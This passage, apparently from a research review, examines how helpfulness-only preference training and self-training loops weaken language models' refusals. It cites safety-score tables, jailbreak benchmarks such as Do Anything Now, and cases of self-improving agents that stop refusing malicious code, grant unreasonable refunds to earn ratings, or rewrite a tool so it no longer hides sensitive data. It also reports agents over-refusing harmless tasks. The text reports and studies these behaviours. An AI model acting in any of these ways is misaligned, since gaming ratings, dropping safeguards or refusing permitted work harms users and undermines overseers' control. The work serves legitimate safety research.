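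Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), another common method, which DeepSeek used for R1, also discards the size of the gap. It draws a group of answers to each request, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the spread of the scores, so when only two scores are possible, a gap of 0.06 has the same effect as a gap of 0.6. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that this gives rare successes a large weight. If 5% of answers comply and the judge prefers them, each compliant answer counts for about +4.4 and each refusal for about −0.2. Mroueh also proves that, with a fixed reference, the share of successful answers settles above where it started. By Mroueh's equation, compliance in the refusal example reaches almost 100% after one round, even with the original reference kept.

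A model that rarely complies can also keep refusing for a while, because training can only reward answers the model produces. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model writes four answers to each request. If it refuses 95% of the time, all four will be refusals on about 81% of requests, and the judge will have no compliant answer to prefer. Once the refusal rate has fallen to 49%, all four will be refusals on only about 6% of requests, so later rounds have many more chances to reward compliance than the first. Sampling more answers per request shortens this delay. With 16 answers, the number DeepSeek drew for each question, a model that refuses 95% of the time would comply at least once on 56% of requests.

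Training a model to prefer one refusal over another can also make it refuse less often. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to prefer the better of two answers to unsafe requests. In most pairs, both answers were refusals. The model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and it dropped similarly on unsafe requests outside the training data.

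This happened because DPO can widen the gap between two answers without making the chosen one more likely. If the network represents the two answers very similarly, making the rejected one less likely also makes the chosen one less likely, and the lost probability moves to other answers. In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a small model to say "No" rather than "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. When they removed the most similar pairs from the safety data, refusals no longer collapsed. A helpfulness loop could produce many such pairs by ranking polite refusals above curt ones, and the model might then refuse less often even if the loop never rewarded a harmful answer.

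Other differences from the worked examples also slow the change. The examples assume that the same request returns in every round, but Yuan and colleagues generated new requests, and R1-Zero was trained on each question only 1.6 times on average. The change can then build up over the rounds only if the model generalises from one harmful request to the next. Most training also stops well short of the ideal solution. With R1-Zero's β of 0.001, a one-point difference in reward would multiply the odds by exp(1000) at that solution, yet its accuracy rose gradually over thousands of steps. When the penalty is this weak, the number and size of the training steps limit the change far more than β does.

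Developers often decide when to stop training by checking answer quality. Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare each copy's answers with the previous copy's on 253 test requests. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer training risked teaching the model to exploit flaws in the reward. Stopping early also limits the damage to refusals, but a check on general answer quality may not detect that damage while scores are still improving.

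## What happened when models were trained for helpfulness alone?

Most helpfulness-only training has been a single pass over preferences from outside the model. Such experiments can't show how changes build up over several rounds, but they do show the direction of change in a first round. They also help distinguish the claim that helpfulness data fail to teach a model to refuse from the claim that such data weaken refusals the model has already learned.

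### Two sets of human comparisons

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the comparisons that Anthropic released as HH-RLHF. Tanwar and Atanasova later trained their small reward models on this data. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, most of which had 52 billion parameters, and chose between two answers at each turn. In one task, they asked for help with any kind of text and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to get harmful answers, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one, which was then treated as the worse answer. The researchers let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

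Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They varied the training data from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below chance on the other kind. Tanwar and Atanasova found the same reversal, but Bai and colleagues' models were up to thirty times larger.

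Size made it easier to learn both aims. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on both kinds of data but gave the harmlessness part a weight λ:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ · harmlessness loss

Raising λ, the weight given to harmlessness in training, from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in the smallest model and by only 1.5% in the largest. Larger models' average accuracy on the two tests changed steeply when the training data was close to all helpfulness or all harmlessness, and was flat in between. A large model apparently needs only a small share of harmlessness data to learn both aims, but still fails to learn both if it gets none.

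The conflict also seems specific to these two aims, since large reward models trained to judge summaries as well as conversations did equally well on both.

Bai and colleagues then trained chat models by reinforcement learning. The reward was the reward model's score minus 0.001 times the KL distance from the starting model. That distance was typically below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. By comparison, a one-point gap between two answers corresponds to a prediction that 73% of people would prefer the higher-scoring one. Training therefore depended almost entirely on the score, and the researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

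Crowdworkers found the helpful-only models "far easier to red-team", meaning easier to provoke into harmful answers, than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, which were still very helpful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which deliberately starts from helpful-only models, likewise describes models trained on both as "significantly more harmless".

This comparison is between two trained models, not between one model before and after training. Both started from a model that imitated a helpful, honest and harmless assistant but had not been trained on harmlessness comparisons. The result is good evidence that helpfulness data don't teach a model to resist harmful requests, but much weaker evidence that they remove resistance, because the starting model had little to begin with.

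Training for both helpfulness and harmlessness could also make models too cautious. Earlier in the project, many of the chat models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the data. A flat "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, while helpfulness takes much longer to learn. Workers had also picked the worse answer each time, so the data contained few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness requests, so rewarding helpfulness can reduce excessive refusals, though it can also make models refuse too little.

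In something close to a loop, the researchers also retrained their models roughly once a week for about five weeks on fresh human comparisons. All 22,000 new comparisons concerned helpfulness, which lowered the harmlessness share of the data from about 31% to 27%. But unlike in Yuan and colleagues' loop, every round reused the original data, including the harmlessness comparisons, because the researchers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new model each time.

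### AI labels without a harm criterion

Human comparisons were too expensive for most open-source developers, so in *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to score answers instead. They took 63,967 requests from six public datasets, none built to test responses to harmful requests, and collected four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. They showed GPT-4 all four answers together and had it score each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

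Harmlessness is not one of the four criteria, although Cui and colleagues mention unsafe output among the problems that preference training is meant to solve. They also trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and three older datasets, including the helpfulness half of Anthropic's comparisons but not the harmlessness half.

This is a helpfulness-only rubric by the definition used here, but it rewards one form of caution. Under the honesty criterion, a model is rewarded for recognizing what it doesn't know and expressing uncertainty accordingly. Rewarding honesty and truthfulness may also reduce the penalty for refusing, since a refusal needn't contain anything false.

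Suppose a refusal gets 5 for honesty, 5 for truthfulness and 1 for each of the other two criteria, for an average of 3. An accurate, compliant answer gets 5 on everything, so averaging cuts the gap from four points on those last two criteria to two points overall. The smaller gap does little to help the refusal under DPO, which uses only which answer scored higher. Even a compliant answer with some factual errors, scoring 3 for honesty and truthfulness and 4 for the rest, would beat the refusal with an average of 3.5. A judge with safety training might score a dangerous answer lower than these criteria suggest.

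UltraFeedback soon became training data for chat models. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on conversations written by GPT-3.5. They then applied DPO to UltraFeedback's preferences, with β set to 0.1. For each request, the chosen answer was the one with the highest average score, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the other three.

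They also filtered the conversations "to focus on helpfulness". An early version of the model had opened its answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. Removing such answers and applying other filters cut the data from 1.47 million conversations to about 200,000. The paper describes these phrases as unwanted disclaimers and doesn't mention removing refusals. But a filter that searches for stock phrases could easily remove some useful caution too, because models often use similar wording when they decline a request or admit a limit.

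Zephyr did well on tests of helpfulness. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores conversations from 1 to 10, it scored 7.34, while Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model ten times its size, scored 6.86. Tunstall and colleagues say their work "does not consider safety considerations" and leave the subject to future research. Zephyr is an example of helpfulness-only training, but none of their benchmarks counts refusals, so it provides no evidence of how such training affects safety.

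### Safety scores at each stage of Tülu 3

To see whether preference training weakens refusals, we need a model that already refuses reliably and safety tests from before and after the training. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) provide both in *Tülu 3*. They turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into chat models in three stages and published the data, the code and the scores after each stage.

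1. Supervised fine-tuning used 939,344 requests with model answers. About 12% of them (110,983) concerned safety or other reasons not to comply, such as questions that nobody can answer.
2. Preference training applied DPO for one pass, with the fine-tuned model as a fixed reference. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 5 on UltraFeedback's four criteria, so the rubric again gave no credit for avoiding harm. The pool of requests for this stage included 63,695 on safety and non-compliance, about 15% of the total, though no single model trained on the whole pool.
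3. Reinforcement learning gave a fixed reward when a program found the answer correct, and nothing otherwise. The smaller two models trained on 29,946 requests involving mathematics or checkable instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The largest trained on mathematics alone. There were no safety requests.

The safety score is the average of six tests. A separate classifier, WildGuard, classifies each answer as a refusal or not, and the model scores a point for refusing a harmful request or, in two of the tests, for answering a harmless one.

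| Model size | After supervised training | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| 70 billion | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| 405 billion | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Safety scores fell during preference training at all three sizes, by 5.9, 5.4 and 2.2 points. Meanwhile, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.4% to 33.5% for the smallest model and from 26.3% to 49.6% for the middle one. The models did not become unsafe by the standards of the time, and the final 8-billion-parameter version still scored 10 points higher on safety than Meta's chat model of the same size.

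The separate tests show where the losses occurred. Several of them use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

| Test | 8B supervised | 8B preference | 8B final | 70B supervised | 70B preference | 70B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| WildGuardTest (plain and disguised requests) | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
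| JailbreakTrigger (13 kinds of jailbreak) | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 86.7 |
| Do Anything Now (jailbreak templates) | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests, some harmless) | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| XSTest (harmful, and harmless but alarming) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.4 |

On Do Anything Now, which combines well-known jailbreak templates with harmful requests, the 70-billion-parameter model failed to refuse about 19 of 300 prompts before preference training and 93 afterwards. This test accounts for three quarters of that model's overall drop and just over half of the smaller model's. Refusals on HarmBench and WildGuardTest changed much less.

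Scores on XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones, rose during preference training. The improvement may reflect fewer refusals of harmless requests, but the combined score isn't enough to confirm that. If those refusals did fall, preference training improved responses to harmless requests that sound dangerous but worsened responses to disguised dangerous ones.

The way DPO gets its pairs could explain this pattern. The judge can prefer compliance over refusal only when a prompt produces both, which is more likely with a jailbreak than with an openly harmful request. Lambert and colleagues don't report how often prompts produced both.

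### What else changed between the stages

The drop in safety came in the stage where a judge scored answers for helpfulness, but the rubric may not have caused all or even most of it, because the source of the answers also changed. For supervised training, the researchers kept answers from people or leading models and had GPT-4o replace those from weaker models. In the preference stage, they drew many answers from a pool that included Llama 3.1 models. Meta's chat versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters scored only 75.2 and 76.5 on the same safety tests. A model that learns from less cautious models may become less cautious, regardless of how the judge scores answers.

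DPO is another possible cause. Razin and colleagues showed that it can reduce refusals even when both answers in most of its training pairs are refusals. The mixture of requests also changed between the stages, and the two smaller models started with scores so high that they had much more room to fall than to rise. Isolating the rubric's effect would require training a second model on the same answers, scored with a harm criterion added.

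The safety tests are also limited because they measure refusals rather than harm. A model that answered a jailbreak with harmless general information would lose the same point as one that gave full instructions. Some of the decline could therefore come from answers that were less blunt than refusals but no more dangerous.

In experiments that changed one thing at a time, Lambert and colleagues also left the safety data out of supervised training. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety score was then 74.7 instead of 93.1, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, stayed at 12.4%. That 18-point difference in safety is three times the later loss in preference training. When they left out WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, safety rose slightly, to 95.2, and the win rate fell to 7.5%. Ordinary chat data may therefore weaken refusals a little even without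 a judge, though a two-point difference between single training runs could be chance.

Another experiment varied the judge. Five models, three from OpenAI and two from Meta, scored the same 10,000 sets of UltraFeedback answers, and the researchers trained a separate model on each judge's preferences. The trained models' safety scores ranged only from 61.6 to 62.8, despite evidence that judges differ in how they treat refusals. UltraFeedback's requests were not chosen to provoke refusals, so the judges may have had few refusals to disagree about. With requests like these, choosing a different judge would do little to protect safety.

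Even developers who measure safety at every stage can accept some loss of it if the average score still improves. Lambert and colleagues chose the preference data that gave the best average over their development tests, while also looking for strength in particular skills. Safety was one of twelve scores in that average. For the smallest model, the 5.9-point loss in safety lowered the average by about 0.5 points, while the gain on AlpacaEval raised it by about 1.8.

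By contrast, the final stage's reward had nothing to do with how a model treats harmful requests. Safety fell by 1.7 points in the smallest model and 0.7 in the middle one, and rose by 1.2 in the largest. Small changes in both directions are consistent with a reward that puts no direct pressure on refusals, as in the analysis by Cho and colleagues. But light training could also explain the small changes, since the middle model barely moved from its reference and the largest trained for only 75 steps.

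Later open models built on this sequence of stages. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) applied the Tülu 3 recipe to the Allen Institute's own base models and split the reinforcement learning into several stages, still with checkable rewards. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept supervised, preference and reinforcement training in the same order but extended the last stage to general chat, including requests whose answers a program can't verify. By Cho and colleagues' reasoning, reinforcement learning on open-ended chat could put the same pressure on refusals as preference training does.

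## What have self-training loops done to refusals when someone measured?

Tülu 3 went through preference training only once. Since late 2025, several groups have measured safety before and after repeated self-training, and their results seem to conflict. In one study every model became less safe, while in another the models were on average at least as safe as before.

Almost all of these loops rewarded correct answers or completed tasks, not helpfulness as defined by a written rubric. The tasks were harmless, so the loops did not score refusals of dangerous requests. Any change in those refusals therefore came mostly from how training on harmless tasks generalised.

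Researchers had reason to expect self-training to cause some loss of safety. Cho and colleagues recount that in 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model can weaken its safety even when the training examples are harmless. That work concerned ordinary fine-tuning, where developers choose the examples and can add safety data. Developers have less room to do this when a model writes its own tasks.

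### Models that write their own tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models that other researchers had put through self-training loops and then released. Most of their evidence comes from Absolute-Zero, a loop in which one model writes coding problems and then solves them. The model earns more reward for writing problems it can learn from, and it also earns reward for correct solutions. A computer runs the code to check the results. People supply no tasks, and the reward does not measure harm.

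Shao and colleagues compared four Absolute-Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. Two were general models, two specialised in code, and none was a chat version. The table shows the percentage of safe answers before and after self-training, except in the last column, which shows the percentage of refusals.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen (refusals) |
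|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| General, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. Some falls are small enough to be chance, such as the first, which amounts to 18 of HarmBench's 400 requests. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, so its falls of 6 to 9 points are too large to be sampling noise.

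Only RedCode-Gen counts refusals directly. The other three tests count an answer as safe if a judge doesn't consider it harmful, and HEx-PHI is especially lenient because only the worst of five grades counts as unsafe. RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code such as viruses and ransomware. The smaller coding model refused 50 of them before self-training and 1 afterwards, and the larger one refused 52 before and 8 afterwards.

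RedCode-Gen is also the test most like the training. Its requests describe a function to write, and Absolute-Zero had rewarded the models for producing working code, never for refusing. A model that learned to answer every coding problem with code would stop refusing on this test before others.

Shao and colleagues ran the loop themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, measuring safety on HarmBench every 10 steps to see how the loss developed. Safety declined gradually throughout, although the self-written problems contained nothing openly harmful. A short round of safety training afterwards restored only part of the lost safety.

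Two other loops started from models that had already learned to follow instructions. AgentGen used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to invent environments and planning tasks, then trained it on records of those tasks. The trained model was also less safe on 2,000 test cases for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser.

SEAgent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, and it trains on tasks that a second component makes harder as it improves. After self-training, its rate of unsafe outcomes on 140 risky tasks rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. In one task, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused, while the self-trained one opened an image editor and started work.

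The increase varied by type of risk. Unsafe outcomes involving phishing websites rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, while those involving captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. The 140 tasks covered ten kinds of risk, so each figure depends on only a handful of cases.

### Models trained to get maths and code right

Cho and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. Their models also earned reward only for correct solutions, but the maths and coding problems came from existing datasets. The researchers trained some of the models themselves and took others from earlier projects.

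They tested each model on 1,418 unsafe requests, both before and after training. The requests came from five sets, which cover hate speech, controversial subjects, physical danger and a broad range of other harms. A classifier labeled each answer as harmful or harmless. Across six models trained with these rewards, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points. In two comparison models that other groups had fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning, the share rose by an average of 24.8 points.

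The results behind these averages differ greatly between starting models. The next table combines Cho and colleagues' published rates for the five sets, weighted by the number of requests in each.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | reward, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reward, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reward, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
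| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | reward, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | reward, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | reward, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | worked examples (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | worked examples (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests before training. The other four reward-trained models became slightly more harmful.

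Even the maths model's improvement is uncertain. Cho and colleagues used a second evaluator, which grades harm from 0 to 4. On the largest test set, the maths model averaged 2.90 before training and 2.86 or 2.76 afterwards, depending on the training algorithm, which is very little change. The classifier ignores vague or very short answers, so the trained models may have given less complete harmful answers without refusing more often.

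The three models that started from an "Instruct" version matter most here, because those versions are chat models that have learned to refuse. Their rates of harmful answers rose by about 1, 2 and 4 percentage points. The first two increases could be chance, but the third is probably real. Nearly all of the third increase comes from the largest test set, where the rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7% and the second evaluator also found more harm.

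### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies include the general Qwen2.5-7B as a starting model and used the same classifier to judge its answers. The share of its answers judged harmful rose from 36.0% to 40.5% after training on Absolute-Zero's self-written coding problems, and from 26.0% to 28.6% after training on existing maths problems. The studies used different requests, and either rise alone could be chance, but both are increases of a few percentage points. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from comparing Shao and colleagues' individual results with Cho and colleagues' average.

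The meaning of a change in safety depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B is a pretrained model without chat training, so it has few learned refusals to lose. It can pass a safety test because its answer is muddled or off topic. If training then teaches it to answer clearly and completely, its harmful rate can rise even if it refuses just as often. This may explain part of the decline in Absolute-Zero's general models, but it can't explain the result on RedCode-Gen, where the coding models had clearly refused almost a third of the requests before training.

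The amount of training also differed. Cho and colleagues stopped training early, and their chat models hardly improved at maths. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.6% on school problems and from 13.3% to 16.7% on AIME 2024, a difficult competition. The two models fine-tuned on worked examples reached 60.0% and 53.3% on AIME 2024. A model that has barely changed will probably keep most of its refusals.

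The fine-tuned models used other data and changed much more, which weakens the comparison between the two training methods. Their extra harmful answers may have little to do with the choice between rewards and worked examples. The data clearly mattered, because the two fine-tuned models ended with similar maths scores, yet one gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests and the other to 44%. A fairer test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with each method, until they had improved by the same amount.

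The studies also formatted their prompts differently. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's standard chat format. Cho and colleagues left it out and ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step". They found that even removing this phrase changed how harmful their largest model's answers were. Chat models learn to refuse in the chat format, so some refusals may already have been missing when Cho and colleagues took their first measurement, which would have left fewer for training to remove.

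Finally, Cho and colleagues ran no test like RedCode-Gen. One of their models had trained on code, but they tested it on the same general requests as their other models. If refusals disappear mainly on requests that resemble the training tasks, a general test could miss most of the loss.

So rewards for correctness do not reliably protect refusals, although refusals of general harmful requests have usually fallen only modestly. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) also describes models that, after harmless training in maths or code, produce reasoning that justifies answering requests they should plainly refuse. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues compared self-written problems with existing ones while holding everything else fixed, so it is unclear whether a model loses more safety when it writes its own problems.

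### Agents that learn without changing their weights

Some agents improve by keeping notes on past tasks or reorganising the steps they follow. This is not training in the usual sense, because the agents' weights stay the same, and deleting the notes should restore the old behaviour. But these cases show how quickly a record of successful work can make an agent refuse less.

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which is much larger than the models in Absolute-Zero. The agent worked through 50 real software problems three times and summarised the strategies that had helped. With these summaries in its prompt, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

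Refusals fell by more than twice as much as successful attacks rose, so a refusal count alone would have overstated the increase in danger. The agent refused 72 fewer of the 160 requests, while the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got harmful help, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, or by 32 requests. In the remaining cases, the agent neither refused nor gave a fully successful answer. RedCode-Gen gives intermediate grades to code that is irrelevant, wrong or only partly malicious.

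In another experiment, a program called AFlow searched for the sequence of steps that made Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct best at coding. After 20 rounds, refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. In the winning sequence, which looks innocuous, the model writes three solutions and then selects one.

Shao and colleagues attribute the fall in refusals to the selection step, which favoured more detailed solutions. In one case it chose code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message. A helpfulness judge can similarly turn a few compliant answers into a general habit. If the model refused each of three attempts independently 36.3% of the time, and the selection step always chose a compliant attempt when there was one, only 4.8% of requests would end in a refusal, close to the 5.6% observed. However, real attempts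 at the same request are not independent, so other parts of the new sequence may have contributed.

Shao and colleagues also studied agents whose notes recorded customer satisfaction, which is closer to a helpfulness reward than correct code is. In a simulation of 100 rounds, a customer service agent behaved safely until about round 60, then abruptly stopped. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

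The same problem appeared in 40 hand-written cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. One medical agent, whose notes recorded that reassurance had pleased patients, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. None of the seven models tested behaved unsafely in these cases without notes, but with notes they did so in about 72% of cases on average. These are failures of care and judgment more than of refusal, but they show how user approval can push an agent towards the wrong answer.

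### Is the experience itself to blame?

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether agents with notes become less safe simply because they have more to read. A longer prompt can make a model perform worse whatever the prompt contains. They let agents collect experience from harmless web tasks and then gave them harmful ones. For a control, they removed the experience and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. The table shows the attack success rate on BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for web agents.

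| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Longer instructions made little difference, so the content of the experience must account for most of the increase. Giving GPT-4o more notes at once also made it less safe, even though each note was harmless. In a related experiment that used experience collected in advance, the attack success rate rose for all seven models, both on web tasks and on instructions for a household robot.

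Zhao and colleagues then examined cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most often, the notes contained a general procedure for completing tasks, or a step, such as lighting a flame, that is harmless in some settings and dangerous in others. The notes are instructions for finishing tasks, and they seldom include conditions for stopping.

In other cases, the notes only corrected the agent's formatting. Without them, the agent had tried to carry out the harmful task but failed to produce a valid command, and the test counted that as safe. This explained 0% to 17% of the changed web cases, depending on the model, and 18% to 39% of the household ones, so here too, part of the measured loss of safety was a gain in competence.

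Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, raise a broader objection to Shao and colleagues' work. Comparing agents before and after self-improvement shows that safety declined overall, but not which changes caused which failures. It also doesn't rule out chance, because agents often behave differently when they repeat the same task.

SEABench compares each self-improving agent with an otherwise identical agent that cannot change itself. Both work as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to email, calendars, health records and finances. The self-improving agent first does ordinary tasks and may rewrite its instructions, memory or tools. It then loses that ability, and both agents are given tasks that they could complete safely but might complete unsafely.

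The feedback is the closest match to a helpfulness-only rubric in any of these studies. A judge scores the agent's work on each ordinary task against written criteria for completing it. The agent sees the result and can try again, for up to three attempts in total. A separate rubric covers safety, but the agent doesn't see those scores.

The improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and their twins failed none. These figures overstate the difference, because the researchers deliberately searched for sequences of tasks in which the improving agent failed and its twin did not. A fairer count includes every version of a test that they tried. On these 3,435 versions, the improving agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the twins 833 times (24%). Even this count may exaggerate the difference, since the search rewrote the tests to look for this kind of failure.

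The gain in usefulness was similar. In the selected sequences, the improving agents completed 47.2% of the safety-test tasks and the twins 35.7%. The improving agents' failures mostly involved caution, not refusal. Some agents turned a demand for speed into a standing rule that let them act without confirmation. One rewrote a tool that had hidden sensitive details by default so that it hid them only on request.

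SEABench shows more convincingly than a simple comparison that self-improvement can cause unsafe behaviour, but Das and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with the twin can't show which change was responsible. Identifying the change would require another agent that differs from the improved one in a single note or tool. Their objection also has no answer yet for loops that change weights. Zhao and colleagues' control deals with prompt length, which has no equivalent in Absolute-Zero.

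### When caution grows

Self-improvement does not always make a model less careful. In a second set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 50 harmful tasks among the harmless ones. The attack success rate kept rising when the notes recorded only successful attempts at the harmful tasks, but it rose much less when the notes included refusals, even alongside successful attempts.

The agents with refusals in their notes also completed fewer harmless tasks, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as over-refusal. They apparently generalised from refusing harmful tasks to holding back on others. The direction of the change therefore depended on which behaviour the agent had recorded.

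Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, tested new drafts in conversations it devised itself and decided when to stop. Depending on the run, Stroganov asked the model to improve itself, make itself happier or do whatever it liked, with no outside score to maximise.

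When asked to improve, the models mostly tested their drafts on ordinary requests for help, which made up 50% to 87% of each model's test conversations. Requests that could serve either a good or a harmful purpose made up at most 8%. Still, safety and care were among the values that the prompts most often gained over time. GPT-5.1 even asked a draft version of itself for instructions for making weapons, to check that it would refuse. The draft refused, but the test set off a warning from OpenAI's content filters.

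In 22 of the 54 runs, the prompt also lost wording about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty at some point. One run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with an eight-word prompt that didn't mention safety.

However, a prompt's wording is weak evidence of how a model behaves. Stroganov compared answers from before and after each of 20 revisions by GPT-4o, and a blind judge did not consistently prefer either version in any of the comparisons. Stroganov did not measure refusals, so the added safety wording may have changed nothing. The models had also already received safety training, which their prompts could not remove.

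A loop can also reduce unnecessary refusals. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), a second model proposed changes to the instructions of Claude Haiku 4.5 over seven rounds, and a separate check rejected changes that made unsafe answers more common. One accepted change told the model not to refuse requests merely on general grounds of legality or terms of service. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 33.3% to 26.7%, while unsafe behaviour stayed at 1.1%. The check rejected two other changes that would have raised unsafe behaviour to 2.2% and 3.3%. Differences this small may reflect only a few answers, but measuring both unsafe behaviour and refusals of harmless requests let the researchers tell a useful fall in refusals from a harmful one.

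### The missing experiment

A brief search found no published experiment that trains a model for several rounds on scores from a written helpfulness-only rubric, tracks its refusals, and compares it with a second copy whose rubric also has a safety criterion. SEABench comes closest. It has written criteria for completing tasks and hidden safety scores, but its agents' weights never change and none of the agents receives feedback on safety.

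The experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers would train two copies of the same safety-trained chat model on the same requests, including harmful ones and harmless ones that sound alarming. The judge, number of rounds and reference model would be the same for both copies, and only the rubrics would differ. After each round, the researchers would count refusals separately for the two kinds of request, and have a person or an independent model check whether the answers that replaced refusals were dangerous.

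It would be just as important to train a third copy only on maths or code, because Shao and colleagues' results suggest that a model can lose refusals under a reward unrelated to how it treats users. If refusals fell by 10 points under the helpfulness-only rubric and by 8 under the maths reward, most of the loss might come from further training of any kind, and rewriting the rubric might do little to prevent it.

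## Do warnings, hedges and admissions of doubt disappear too?

Ordinary questions about medicine, law or history often call for warnings and admissions of doubt, so a judge scores this caution in every round. A slight preference for confident answers can then add up over the rounds, as in the earlier worked example on hedges. In the clearest published case of a rubric with that preference, the developers pointed out the problem themselves.

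### The Kimi K2 rubrics

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes two kinds of reward. Automatic checks scored tasks such as mathematics and code. For tasks without a single right answer, such as creative writing and open-ended questions, the model ranked its own answers by comparing them in pairs. It used general "core" rubrics, "prescriptive" rubrics meant to stop it from gaming the reward, and unpublished rubrics that staff wrote for particular kinds of instruction.

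There are three core rubrics:

- **Clarity and relevance.** The answer should be succinct, deal fully with what the user wants and leave out unnecessary detail. When the user expects a choice, it should offer a single, well-defined one.
- **Conversational fluency and engagement.** The answer should keep up a natural dialogue, add relevant observations, ask follow-up questions sparingly and suit its tone to the situation.
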